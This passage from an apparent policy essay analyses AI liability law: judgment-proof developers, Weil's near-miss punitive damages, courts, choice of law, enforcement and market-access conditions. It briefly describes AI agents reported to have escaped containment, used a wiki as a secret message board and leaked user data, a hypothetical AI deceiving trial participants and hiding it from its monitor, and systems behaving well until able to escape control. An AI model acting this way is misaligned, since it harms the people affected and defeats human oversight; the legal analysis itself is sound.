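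### How much of the risk does a developer bear?

Suppose a developer can pay at most A, and its model has a probability p of causing harm that costs H. The most it can expect to pay in damages is:

expected payment = p × (the smaller of A and H)

If A is $50 billion and H is $5 trillion, the developer bears 1 per cent of the risk it creates. With a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million a year.

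A developer that can pay at most $50 billion has no financial reason to make a larger disaster less costly, unless it could bring the cost below that amount. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) compares two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either case, so it will choose the more dangerous release if that is more profitable. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the title of a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

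The prospect of ruin can also lead a developer to take new risks. If a lawsuit over a disaster takes five years, the developer could spend that time rushing out a more dangerous model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

In the worst cases, nobody would be able to pay compensation or claim it. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, no one could sue over human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts.

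### Would a negligence rule make developers more careful?

Liability conventions usually impose strict liability, which Ramakrishnan thinks is the wrong rule for harm this large. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing, so better precautions could save it from bankruptcy.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows each regime's cost to the developer under strict liability, and its cost to society, counting both the precautions and the expected harm.

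| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 per cent | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 per cent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 per cent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 per cent | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. If a court would excuse any developer that had the advanced regime, the developer would pay only that regime's $50 million price, which is less than the basic regime would cost it.

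Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to encourage the comprehensive regime too, but on these figures the rule would not be enough. The developer would do better to spend $10 million on the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, even if only the comprehensive regime protected it from liability.

Victims would also lose the benefits of strict liability. Ramakrishnan would ease their burden of proof by letting a jury infer negligence when a model has clearly malfunctioned.

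Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors personally liable if their company wrongfully causes a catastrophe and had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks. This would combine well with strict liability. Directors could never pay for the damage, but they would still have their own savings to lose when the company had nothing left.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes keeping strict liability but adding punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay for the catastrophes they risk while they still have money. When an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add a sum to the ordinary compensation to reflect the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen.

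In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

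The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). Weil wants developers to expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause. Ordinary compensation covers the part that a court can make them pay, so punitive damages must cover the remainder, N. The formula divides N among the claimants:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is one claimant's punitive damages.
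- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the system could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the larger risk. If halving the expected injury would halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the larger risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
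- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

In the clinical trial, each participant suffered 1 per cent of the compensable harm and so receives 1 per cent of N. Suppose instead that deception caused half of the injuries, with an EP of 1, and routine dosing errors caused the other half, with an EP of 0.2. EA would then be 0.6. The deceived participants would receive about $33 million each and the others about $7 million each. The total would still be $2 billion.

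Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, but this works only if that harm was certain to happen. If the trial had a one in ten chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, not $10 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $20 billion. Using the $10 million figure gives an award of $2 billion, so the developer's expected payment would have been only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

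### Are near misses common enough?

The rarer near misses are, the larger the punitive damages for each one have to be, until they exceed what the developer can pay. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses, or "warning shots", for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably could not deter the most extreme risks.

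For the developer that has $50 billion and could cause a $5 trillion disaster, near misses would have to be at least 100 times as likely as the disaster. If the disaster had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the developer would need to face a one in 100 chance each year of a near miss that cost it all $50 billion.

Recent events suggest that near misses are fairly common. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed, within a few weeks of each other, serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and entered a non-public Australian government portal.

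These incidents did little damage, though. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) described the data known to have been compromised by late July as "fairly benign" because it consisted of answers to a hacking benchmark. To justify punitive damages in the billions, a claimant would have to show that agents that stole test answers also posed a serious risk of far greater harm.

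The most dangerous systems may give the least warning. Weil accepts that an AI system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that developers might eliminate the small incidents without doing much to reduce the large risk. The EP term is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if courts can measure it.

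Developers would have more reason to hide near misses or to avoid looking for them. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages companies from investigating their products and suggests extra damages for those that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause. A convention could require developers to report near misses and let its members share the reports.

### Can a court put a price on the risk?

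Weil would have specialists test each route by which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing the catastrophe and the chance that a capable model would do so. They would multiply these two probabilities by the size of the harm, then add up the results for all the routes to get a minimum figure for N.

Such estimates could differ widely. If one expert put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.02 per cent and another at 2 per cent, N would be either $200 million or $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to judge how large a risk is, and must do so earlier than a jury, which can see how the system failed. That reply is in tension with Weil's rule that N should reflect only what the developer knew or should have known before the failure. A regulator can also decide that a risk is too high without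 putting an exact dollar figure on it.

American law presents further obstacles. It generally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and the $20 million in the clinical trial is 200 times the participant's loss. Weil thinks legislation is more likely than court rulings to change these rules. But courts are reluctant to award such large multiples partly because of the constitutional right to due process, which an ordinary statute can't override.

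Courts in other countries may refuse to enforce punitive awards, so it might be better for a convention to charge developers for near misses and pay the money into a compensation fund. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Victims would have less reason to sue if they received only ordinary compensation, so the fund would need the power to bring cases itself.

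### Lawsuits or regulation?

In a 2024 article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. They doubted tort law could deal with very large harms or change quickly enough, and feared some developers would ignore the threat of liability. They also worried that strict liability would discourage innovation.

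Weil replied that liability should be the main tool, because it makes developers pay for risks they now impose on others. Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and nobody knows which rules would make a highly capable model safe. Regulators can require precautions that already exist, but a developer that must pay for any harm also has a reason to invent better ones. Weil preferred to encourage innovation through subsidies rather than weaker liability, and argued that legislators could set the liability rules in advance instead of waiting for courts to do so.

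To address developers that underestimate the danger, Weil would require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. Requiring cover for a possible $5 trillion loss would amount to a ban, because no insurer could sell the policy. If regulators required less cover, the developer would again have no financial reason to care about losses above the required amount.

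Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do medicines. Liability is also poorly suited to government-run AI projects, because governments respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026, with those capabilities emerging, Ramakrishnan wanted the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent bodies the power to check. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, still favours liability, and calls for legal changes that would make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

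The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts say American law may not cover rogue AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants companies to be liable, but objects when people, such as the investor Joe Lonsdale, treat liability as a reason not to regulate them (Marcus, 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*).

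Weil's argument is strong for harm that a developer can pay for, because the developer usually knows best how to prevent it. For a $5 trillion disaster, the argument depends on frequent near misses and on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well. Governments would have to rely mainly on regulation before release to prevent disasters on that scale.

### How should a fund share out too little money?

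Weil objects that capping liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power, makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. For the largest losses, a convention would have to focus on compensation. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes compensation without proof of fault as a "net" that can help victims quickly, and contrasts it with rules meant to assign blame and deter harm.

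Suppose a disaster costs $5 trillion and kills 100,000 people, whose families each have a claim for $2 million. The developer's assets, its insurance and a fund provide $100 billion in total. The table compares three ways of sharing it.

| Rule | Each bereaved family receives | Other claimants receive, per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $40,000 | 2 cents |
| Deaths and injuries first | $1 million | Nothing |
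| $200,000 for each death, then equal shares | About $229,000 | 1.6 cents |

When money runs short, the 1992 oil fund convention pays all claimants the same proportion of their claims, while the 2009 aircraft convention pays for death and injury first. Priority for death and injury is the better rule for an AI disaster. It costs other claimants only 2 cents per dollar, and businesses can insure their property in advance more easily than families can insure against death or injury.

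The quickest payment would be a fixed $200,000 for each death, which the fund could make within weeks because it would need to confirm only the death and its link to the disaster. It could work out individual losses later. For other claims, it would have to start by paying a very low percentage and raise it once the total became clear. If it paid the first claimants in full, the money would run out after 2 per cent of the claims.

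A convention could also require states to top up the fund. Covering the missing $4.9 trillion would cost each of State A's 100 million taxpayers $49,000, and no government is likely to promise that. If the fund spent its $100 billion on the bereaved families, paying the rest of their claims would cost each taxpayer $1,000. A duty limited to death and injury is therefore more realistic. All the Parties could share this duty, in case the disaster ruined State A as well.

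These payments would do little to make the developer careful, since it would already have lost everything. The duty to top up could influence State A, which has the power to stop a dangerous release. But if the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, a $100 billion promise has an expected cost of only $100 million a year, compared with $5 billion in expected harm. A separate treaty duty to test models before release would give State A a much firmer obligation to prevent the disaster.

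## Where could victims sue, and would the judgment be enforced?

Before the developer pays anything, a court must agree to hear the claim of the families in State D and decide which country's law governs it. If the developer keeps its money abroad, a court there must also agree to enforce the judgment. Under present law, the families could fail at any of these steps, even if they could prove that the model caused the blackout.

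### Which court would take the case?

The families would normally sue first in their home country, where a court might well accept the case. Under the EU's rules, victims can sue a company from another member state either where the damage occurred or where the event that caused it took place.

American courts require more than an injury within the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine made in England injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear the claim, because the manufacturer had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. By the same reasoning, the developer in State A could argue that it supplied its model only to the firm in State C and never sought business in State D.

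The families could instead sue in State A, where the developer has its headquarters and the courts clearly have authority over it. But courts in the United States and some other common-law countries can decline a case that they think belongs elsewhere, under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*. The judge first checks that another country offers an adequate court, then weighs practical matters, such as where the witnesses are, and each country's interest in the dispute. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a case about a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court gave less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court than to an American claimant's. It added that less generous law abroad is rarely a good reason to keep the case.

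The Indian government and victims of the Bhopal gas leak sued Union Carbide in New York, where India argued that its own courts could not handle litigation on that scale. In 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India because Indian staff had run the plant and most of the witnesses and records were there. The judge required Union Carbide to accept the Indian courts' authority, give up any defence based on time limits and agree to pay whatever those courts awarded after a fair process. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1987 but removed the requirement to pay, reasoning that New York law already allowed victims to enforce foreign judgments. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for 470 million dollars, less than a sixth of what India had claimed. The company clearly preferred to fight in India, though nobody knows what a New York jury would have awarded.

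The families in State D would have a better argument for keeping their case in State A's courts than the Bhopal victims had for keeping theirs in New York, because the developer trained, tested and released the model in State A, even though the damaged grid and the hospital records are in State D. Dismissal would also be less likely if State A were an EU member, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005) that courts cannot use this doctrine to turn away a claim against a defendant based in their own country.

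### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A court in California has faced the same question about an AI company. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. The claimants say two OpenAI employees had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it had concluded the threat did not meet its threshold for doing so. By November, 41 lawsuits were before a federal court in California, as McIntyre reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

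One injured student's family first sued in British Columbia, then withdrew the claim. John Rice, a lawyer for the families, explains why in Mach's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (2026). Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering at about 475,000 Canadian dollars, and their largest punitive award so far is 1.5 million. Parents in British Columbia can recover almost nothing for the death of a child, because the province's law mainly replaces lost financial support. California generally doesn't cap such compensation for pain and suffering outside medical cases, and it lets families claim for the loss of love and companionship. Rice has an interest in presenting the contrast starkly, but Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles quoted by CFJC Today, was not surprised by the families' choice.

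OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to Canada. It argued that a California court could not subpoena the police, mental-health staff, school officials or much of the evidence on causation, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It also argued that British Columbia's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's, as Weichel reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The claimants replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California.

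Both descriptions of the evidence may be right, since the decision not to call the police and the shooting happened in different countries. OpenAI's argument about British Columbia's interest is weaker, because the province has sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. That may not be decisive, since India's government also wanted to stay in New York. *Piper* is an obstacle to the families' complaint about low compensation, but it allows an exception where the remedy abroad is so poor that it amounts to none. Parents who could recover little more than funeral costs have a reasonable claim to that exception.

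OpenAI has since also asked for dismissal on other grounds, including that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots. The litigation was still active in California on 5 December, when The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a judge there had ordered the release of the shooter's messages.

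In another Canadian case, OpenAI took the opposite position, arguing that the case belonged in an American court. News publishers had sued it in Ontario for training ChatGPT on their articles. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected OpenAI's argument on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Companies and victims both look for the court that suits them, and the dispute over where to sue can take months or years before anyone examines the harm.

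### Which country's law would apply?

A court that accepts a case may still apply another country's law. The Tumbler Ridge families could keep their case in California and still have the judge apply British Columbia's limits on compensation. In the blackout case, suppose that 100 of the dead were children. If State A's law gives parents $2 million for each child and State D's law gives them $10,000 for each funeral, the choice of law changes the total compensation by $199 million.

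The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law its members' courts apply to most injuries outside a contract. Under the general rule in Article 4, courts apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where its cause or indirect consequences are. A court would therefore apply State D's law to a death in State D. If a car maker in another country ran short of parts because a factory in State D stood idle, its loss would be an indirect consequence and would not make that other country's law apply. There are exceptions, for example if the case is clearly more closely connected with another country or if both sides live in the same country.

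Article 5 has a separate rule for defective products. The court applies the first of these laws that fits:

1. the law of the country where the victim lived, if the product was on sale there;
2. the law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was on sale there;
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on sale there.

If the company could not reasonably have foreseen the sale of that product, or one of the same type, in the chosen country, the court applies the law of the company's own country instead.

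The deployer in State C sold its grid software in State D, so the first rule leads to State D's law. The developer could argue that its product was the model, which it sold only in State C, and that it could not have foreseen anyone selling the model in State D as part of other software. A court might well reject this argument, especially if the developer sold a similar model directly to customers in State D. If the court accepted it, two claims over the same death would be governed by different laws, with State D's law applying to the deployer and State A's law to the developer.

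Some American states apply the law of the place of injury, but most weigh each state's connections to the case or its interest in having its law applied, which makes the result harder to predict. In product liability cases, China's choice-of-law statute applies the law of the place where the victim lives by default, but lets the victim choose the law of the manufacturer's main place of business.

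A convention would reduce the importance of these differences but not remove them, because every Party would apply the same rules on who is liable and what victims must prove, but not necessarily on how much they receive. The Vienna Convention on nuclear damage leaves the nature and extent of compensation to the law of the court that hears the case. If an AI convention did the same, the parents of a dead child could still receive 2 million dollars in one country and 10,000 in another. Drafters could set a minimum payment for each death, or borrow from Rome II's rule on environmental damage, which lets victims choose the law of the country where the event that caused the damage took place.

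### Would State A enforce the judgment?

If a court in State D orders the developer to pay 40 billion dollars, no general rule of international law obliges State A to enforce the order. The law of many American states favours enforcement if the foreign court was fair and had proper authority over the defendant. Chinese courts require a treaty or evidence that the other country would enforce a Chinese judgment.

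A long dispute between Ecuadorian villagers and the oil company Texaco shows how badly disagreements over jurisdiction and enforcement can go. The villagers sued in New York in 1993 over pollution in the Amazon, and Texaco persuaded the court to send the case to Ecuador. Ecuador's courts eventually ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay about 9.5 billion dollars. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the villagers' American lawyer had obtained the judgment through fraud, and barred its enforcement in the United States. A convention might have spared the villagers years of argument over which country should hear the case, but it would not have made the judgment enforceable, since liability treaties also let courts refuse to enforce judgments obtained by fraud.

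The nearest thing to a worldwide agreement on enforcement is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention. It is a treaty of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, and came into force in September 2023. Courts in the other member states must enforce a qualifying judgment on much the same terms as under the Vienna Convention.

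The first difficulty is the convention's limited membership. In May 2025, HCCH's status table showed 33 parties, including the European Union and nearly all its members, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States had signed but not ratified, and neither China nor Canada appeared in the table. The convention would therefore not have helped the families in State D if the developer was American or Chinese. A member can also refuse treaty relations with another member whose courts it distrusts, although none had done so by July 2025, according to Conflict of Laws' *The HCCH 2019 Judgments Convention enters into force for the United Kingdom*.

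Even if States A and D both belonged, the judgment would have to qualify under Article 5, which lists the acceptable links between a case and the court that decided it. The table shows how the most relevant links apply to a judgment from State D against the developer.

| Link required by Article 5 | Does State D's judgment qualify? |
|---|---|
| The company has its seat or main place of business in State D | No, both are in State A |
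| The claim arose from the activities of the company's branch in State D | Only if it had such a branch, and a separate local subsidiary does not count |
| The company expressly accepted the court's authority during the case | Very unlikely |
| The company argued the merits without contesting the court's authority in time | Only if its lawyers missed an obvious chance to object |
| The case concerns death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and the act that directly caused it occurred in State D | Disputed |

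The last link, Article 5(1)(j), gives the families their best chance. It depends on where the harmful act took place, "irrespective of where that harm occurred". The developer would argue that its relevant acts were training and releasing the model, both in State A. The families could reply that the text does not specify whose act counts, and that the act directly causing the deaths was the shutdown of a substation in State D. The developer's reading seems more likely to succeed, because the families' reading would nearly make the rule depend on where the harm occurred. A court might even decide that the model acted where its computer ran. A judgment from State B, where none of the victims live, would then qualify, but one from State D would not.

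Even if victims won that argument, Article 5(1)(j) would still exclude most of the money, because it covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. If ruined machinery and spoiled goods made up $4 billion of the $40 billion, businesses that had only lost trade could not use the article to recover the other $36 billion.

Article 10 also lets State A refuse to enforce damages that do not compensate for an actual loss. If State D's court awarded a family 2 million dollars in compensation and 20 million in the kind of punitive damages Weil proposes for near catastrophes, State A could enforce the first sum and refuse the second.

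The convention excludes whole categories of claims, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property and the activities of armed forces. The Canadian publishers therefore could not use it to collect for breach of copyright, and the Australian mayor in Tran's example could not have used it to enforce a defamation judgment won at home against OpenAI. The mayor would have faced another obstacle in California, because the SPEECH Act, a 2010 American law, generally bars courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech. A member state with a strong interest in excluding a specific matter can also do so by declaration, and State A might exclude AI accidents this way.

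When a judgment falls outside the Hague convention, Article 15 still leaves each country free to enforce it under national law, and State A might do so. The families might also find assets in State D, or a local importer to sue. But they would have to spend years on a case in State D before learning whether State A would enforce the judgment.

### Where does an AI incident occur?

Liability conventions remove this uncertainty by specifying in advance which courts can hear claims and requiring the other parties to enforce their judgments. According to the text published by the NEA, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability treats both as basic principles, along with equal treatment of all victims and the free transfer of compensation between countries. The Hague convention leaves nuclear damage and pollution from ships to such specialised treaties. Later treaties on enforcement also take precedence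 over it between states that belong to both, so an AI convention could set its own enforcement rule.

The nuclear treaties generally give jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the incident occurred, whereas the 1992 oil convention gives it to the courts of any member state where the pollution caused damage, wherever the ship was.

The nuclear rule depends on a fixed place. The Paris Convention covers listed types of installation and excludes reactors that power ships and other vehicles. It defines a nuclear incident as an occurrence or series of occurrences "having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage.

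Applied to the blackout, that definition could point to the training in State A, the computer in State B, the deployer's decisions in State C or the grid in State D. The data centre is the closest match to a reactor. But a cloud company may send one request to State B and the next to another country with idle computers, so the competent court would depend on which computer was free at the time.

If nobody can say with certainty where a nuclear incident occurred, the Vienna Convention sends the case to the courts of the state where the operator's installation is. The AI equivalent would probably be the developer's home state. If almost every AI incident were hard to locate, this exception would become the ordinary rule, and the families in State D would have to sue in State A.

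### Which court should a convention choose?

An AI convention could avoid the question of where an incident occurred by choosing the court in another way.

| Court | Advantage for victims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm occurred | They can sue at home, in their own language and close to their evidence | The developer's home state must trust and enforce the judgment |
| The developer's seat | The court can reach the developer's assets directly | Victims must litigate abroad, perhaps before judges who favour a national champion |
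| An international tribunal | One neutral body can decide for everyone | States must create it, pay for it and agree to obey it |

The place of harm is the best default forum. Victims did not choose to deal with a company in State A, and a developer with 15 billion dollars can afford lawyers in State D more easily than a bereaved family can afford them in State A. The oil convention already works this way. If drafters chose the developer's home state instead, they would have to forbid State A's courts to send cases abroad. Otherwise those courts could turn the families away, as US courts did when they sent the Bhopal victims' claims to India.

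Developers would object that a court in State D might be hostile to a foreign company, especially with 300 people dead and the country demanding payment. The usual exceptions for fraud and unfair hearings partly address this concern, but State A's judges would apply them, and in a 40-billion-dollar case they might be tempted to stretch the exceptions to protect a major employer.

Letting victims sue where they were harmed works less well if one flaw in an AI model causes blackouts in 20 countries. Twenty courts would then examine the same model, and they might disagree about whether it caused the blackouts. If the developer's liability were capped, the fastest courts could award all the money before the slowest had heard any witnesses. When an attack on an aircraft causes damage in several countries, the 2009 aircraft convention sends claims to the courts of the state whose airspace the aircraft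 was in, or about to leave, at the time, but an AI model has no equivalent location.

An international tribunal would be most useful here. It could decide once, for all 20 countries, whether the model caused the blackouts, and leave national courts to work out what each person had lost. It could then divide a limited fund among the countries. After Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, the United Nations Compensation Commission dealt with about 2.7 million claims, more than a blackout is likely to produce, and awarded about 52 billion dollars. But that took three decades, and the Commission had two advantages that an AI tribunal would lack: the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable, and Iraq's oil exports paid for the awards.

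The tribunal could also settle disputes over enforcement. If State A's courts refused to enforce a judgment from State D because they considered the hearing unfair, the families could ask the tribunal to decide whether it was. The tribunal would be a neutral check on State D's courts for the developer and on State A's courts for the families. The Paris Convention already gives an international tribunal the similarly narrow task of choosing the competent court when more than one country has a claim to the case.

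## How could a convention reach developers in states that do not join?

A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. If State A stays out of the convention, its courts need not enforce a judgment from State D, and its government need not make the developer buy insurance. Even if State A joins, the developer could move its headquarters to a country that has not joined.

Parties to the convention control who does business on their own territory, so they can set market-access conditions that a foreign company must meet before it may sell there. These conditions apply wherever the company is based, so it cannot avoid them by moving.

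### How the oil convention deals with foreign ships

Shipowners can register a tanker in almost any country, including one that has joined no liability treaty. The 1992 oil convention still covers these ships by having them checked at port. Article VII, reprinted in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), requires insurance for any ship, "wherever registered", that carries more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk into or out of a Party's port.

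Any Party can certify that a ship from a non-party state is insured, and the other Parties must accept the certificate. A Party that doubts the insurer could pay can ask to consult with the issuing state. An insurer that wants to end a policy early must give the authorities three months' notice.

After a spill, victims can sue the shipowner's insurer in their own country, without help from the ship's home state. More than 120 states belong to the IOPC Funds, so an owner who refused to insure would lose access to a large share of the world's ports. But the required cover is small by AI standards. An owner's liability is normally capped at about $120 million, even for the largest tanker, and $5 billion of cover for an AI developer would be about 40 times as much.

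### The same conditions for AI

An AI convention could copy this system in six steps.

1. Each Party bans the sale of frontier models, and of products built on them, unless the model has a certificate. The ban applies to domestic and foreign developers alike.
2. The developer buys insurance for harm in any Party, under a policy that lets victims claim directly from the insurer.
3. It names a local agent who can accept court papers on its behalf.
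4. It agrees in writing that courts in the Party where harm occurs can hear claims against it.
5. One Party's regulator checks the documents and issues a certificate, which the other Parties accept.
6. Cloud companies, app stores and business customers check for the certificate before they offer or buy the model, as port authorities do with tankers.

The first step has to cover products as well as models, because the model in the blackout case reached State D inside the deployer's software.

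Suppose the certificate requires $5 billion of insurance. Victims of the blackout could then collect 12.5 cents for each dollar they lost, even if State A had refused to join and the developer ignored the lawsuit.

A developer that had consented in writing to a court's authority could not argue, as the English manufacturer did in *Nicastro*, that it never sought business where the harm occurred. The US Supreme Court allowed a similar condition in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), upholding a Pennsylvania law that requires companies registering to do business there to accept the authority of its courts.

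However, consent would not make State A enforce the judgment. To collect the other $35 billion, victims would have to find the developer's property in member states or rely on the threat of withdrawing its certificate. If the developer earned $1.5 billion a year from access to those states' markets, it would do better to leave than to pay. The amount of compulsory insurance therefore matters more to victims than the other conditions.

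### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to put pressure on governments. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators meet common standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialised chips to that country.

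The proposal builds on existing practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of countries that don't meet international safety standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, reviews countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They accept that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

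Certification could also depend on a country enforcing the trade restrictions itself, so a government that failed to do so would lose its own certificate. This would address a common problem with treaties, which is that governments often avoid punishing a violator because each hopes another will take on the burden. Trager and colleagues warn that this stricter version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

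They want countries to support licensing with liability rules but do not design a compensation system. A liability convention could add one by requiring states to enforce other members' judgments before they can be certified. State A would then have a reason to help victims collect the $35 billion that insurance did not cover.

The import ban would cost even a careful, fully insured developer its export markets because of its government's choices. It would also be hard to police. Inspectors can check whether a tanker has a certificate, but they can't tell from looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped design it.

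### Controlling the interface

Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* proposes enforcing rules through these interfaces. An organisation of states, companies, researchers and civil society, started by the European Union, would register or license the interfaces of high-risk models. Interfaces that broke its rules could lose their registration or access keys, or appear on a public blacklist.

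Bayer also suggests an internet domain, .aiapi, run with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. Customers and automated tools could then see at once whether an interface was registered. A liability convention could make proof of insurance a condition of registration, so buyers could use the domain to check for the certificate.

Bayer argues that the system would not need coercion by states. That seems optimistic for developers in non-party states, because a company outside the register could keep selling through an ordinary web address, and a government would probably have to stop customers from using it. Bayer acknowledges that developers could evade the system with unregistered or cloned interfaces, and that it would miss some private systems.

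### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) contains a simpler market-access condition. Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to name an agent who lives there permanently and can accept court papers. It would send the agent's details and written acceptance to the Attorney General, who would keep a public register. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer from deploying its system in the country without naming an agent.

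Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill. In June 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the bill's last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office would also require foreign developers to register.

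An agent saves victims from having to deliver court papers abroad. But the bill requires neither insurance nor consent to the court's authority, so a foreign developer could name an agent and still dispute jurisdiction or refuse to pay. The deployer could then be liable in the developer's place and, despite having a right to recover the money from the developer, might get little back.

| Approach | Who needs approval | Main condition | What victims gain |
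|---|---|---|---|
| Oil convention's rule, applied to AI | Each developer | Insurance, an agent and consent to jurisdiction | An insurer they can sue at home |
| Trager and colleagues | Each country | Laws and regulators that meet common standards | Little directly, unless the standards cover compensation |
| Bayer | Each interface to a high-risk model | Compliance with safety principles | Little directly, unless registration requires insurance |
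| AI LEAD Act | Each foreign developer | A local agent | An easier start to the lawsuit, and a deployer to sue if the developer is out of reach |

### Hosted services and downloadable models

Market-access conditions work best on hosted services that depend on paying customers. If a developer loses its certificate, cloud companies and businesses in member states stop buying, and its income there falls.

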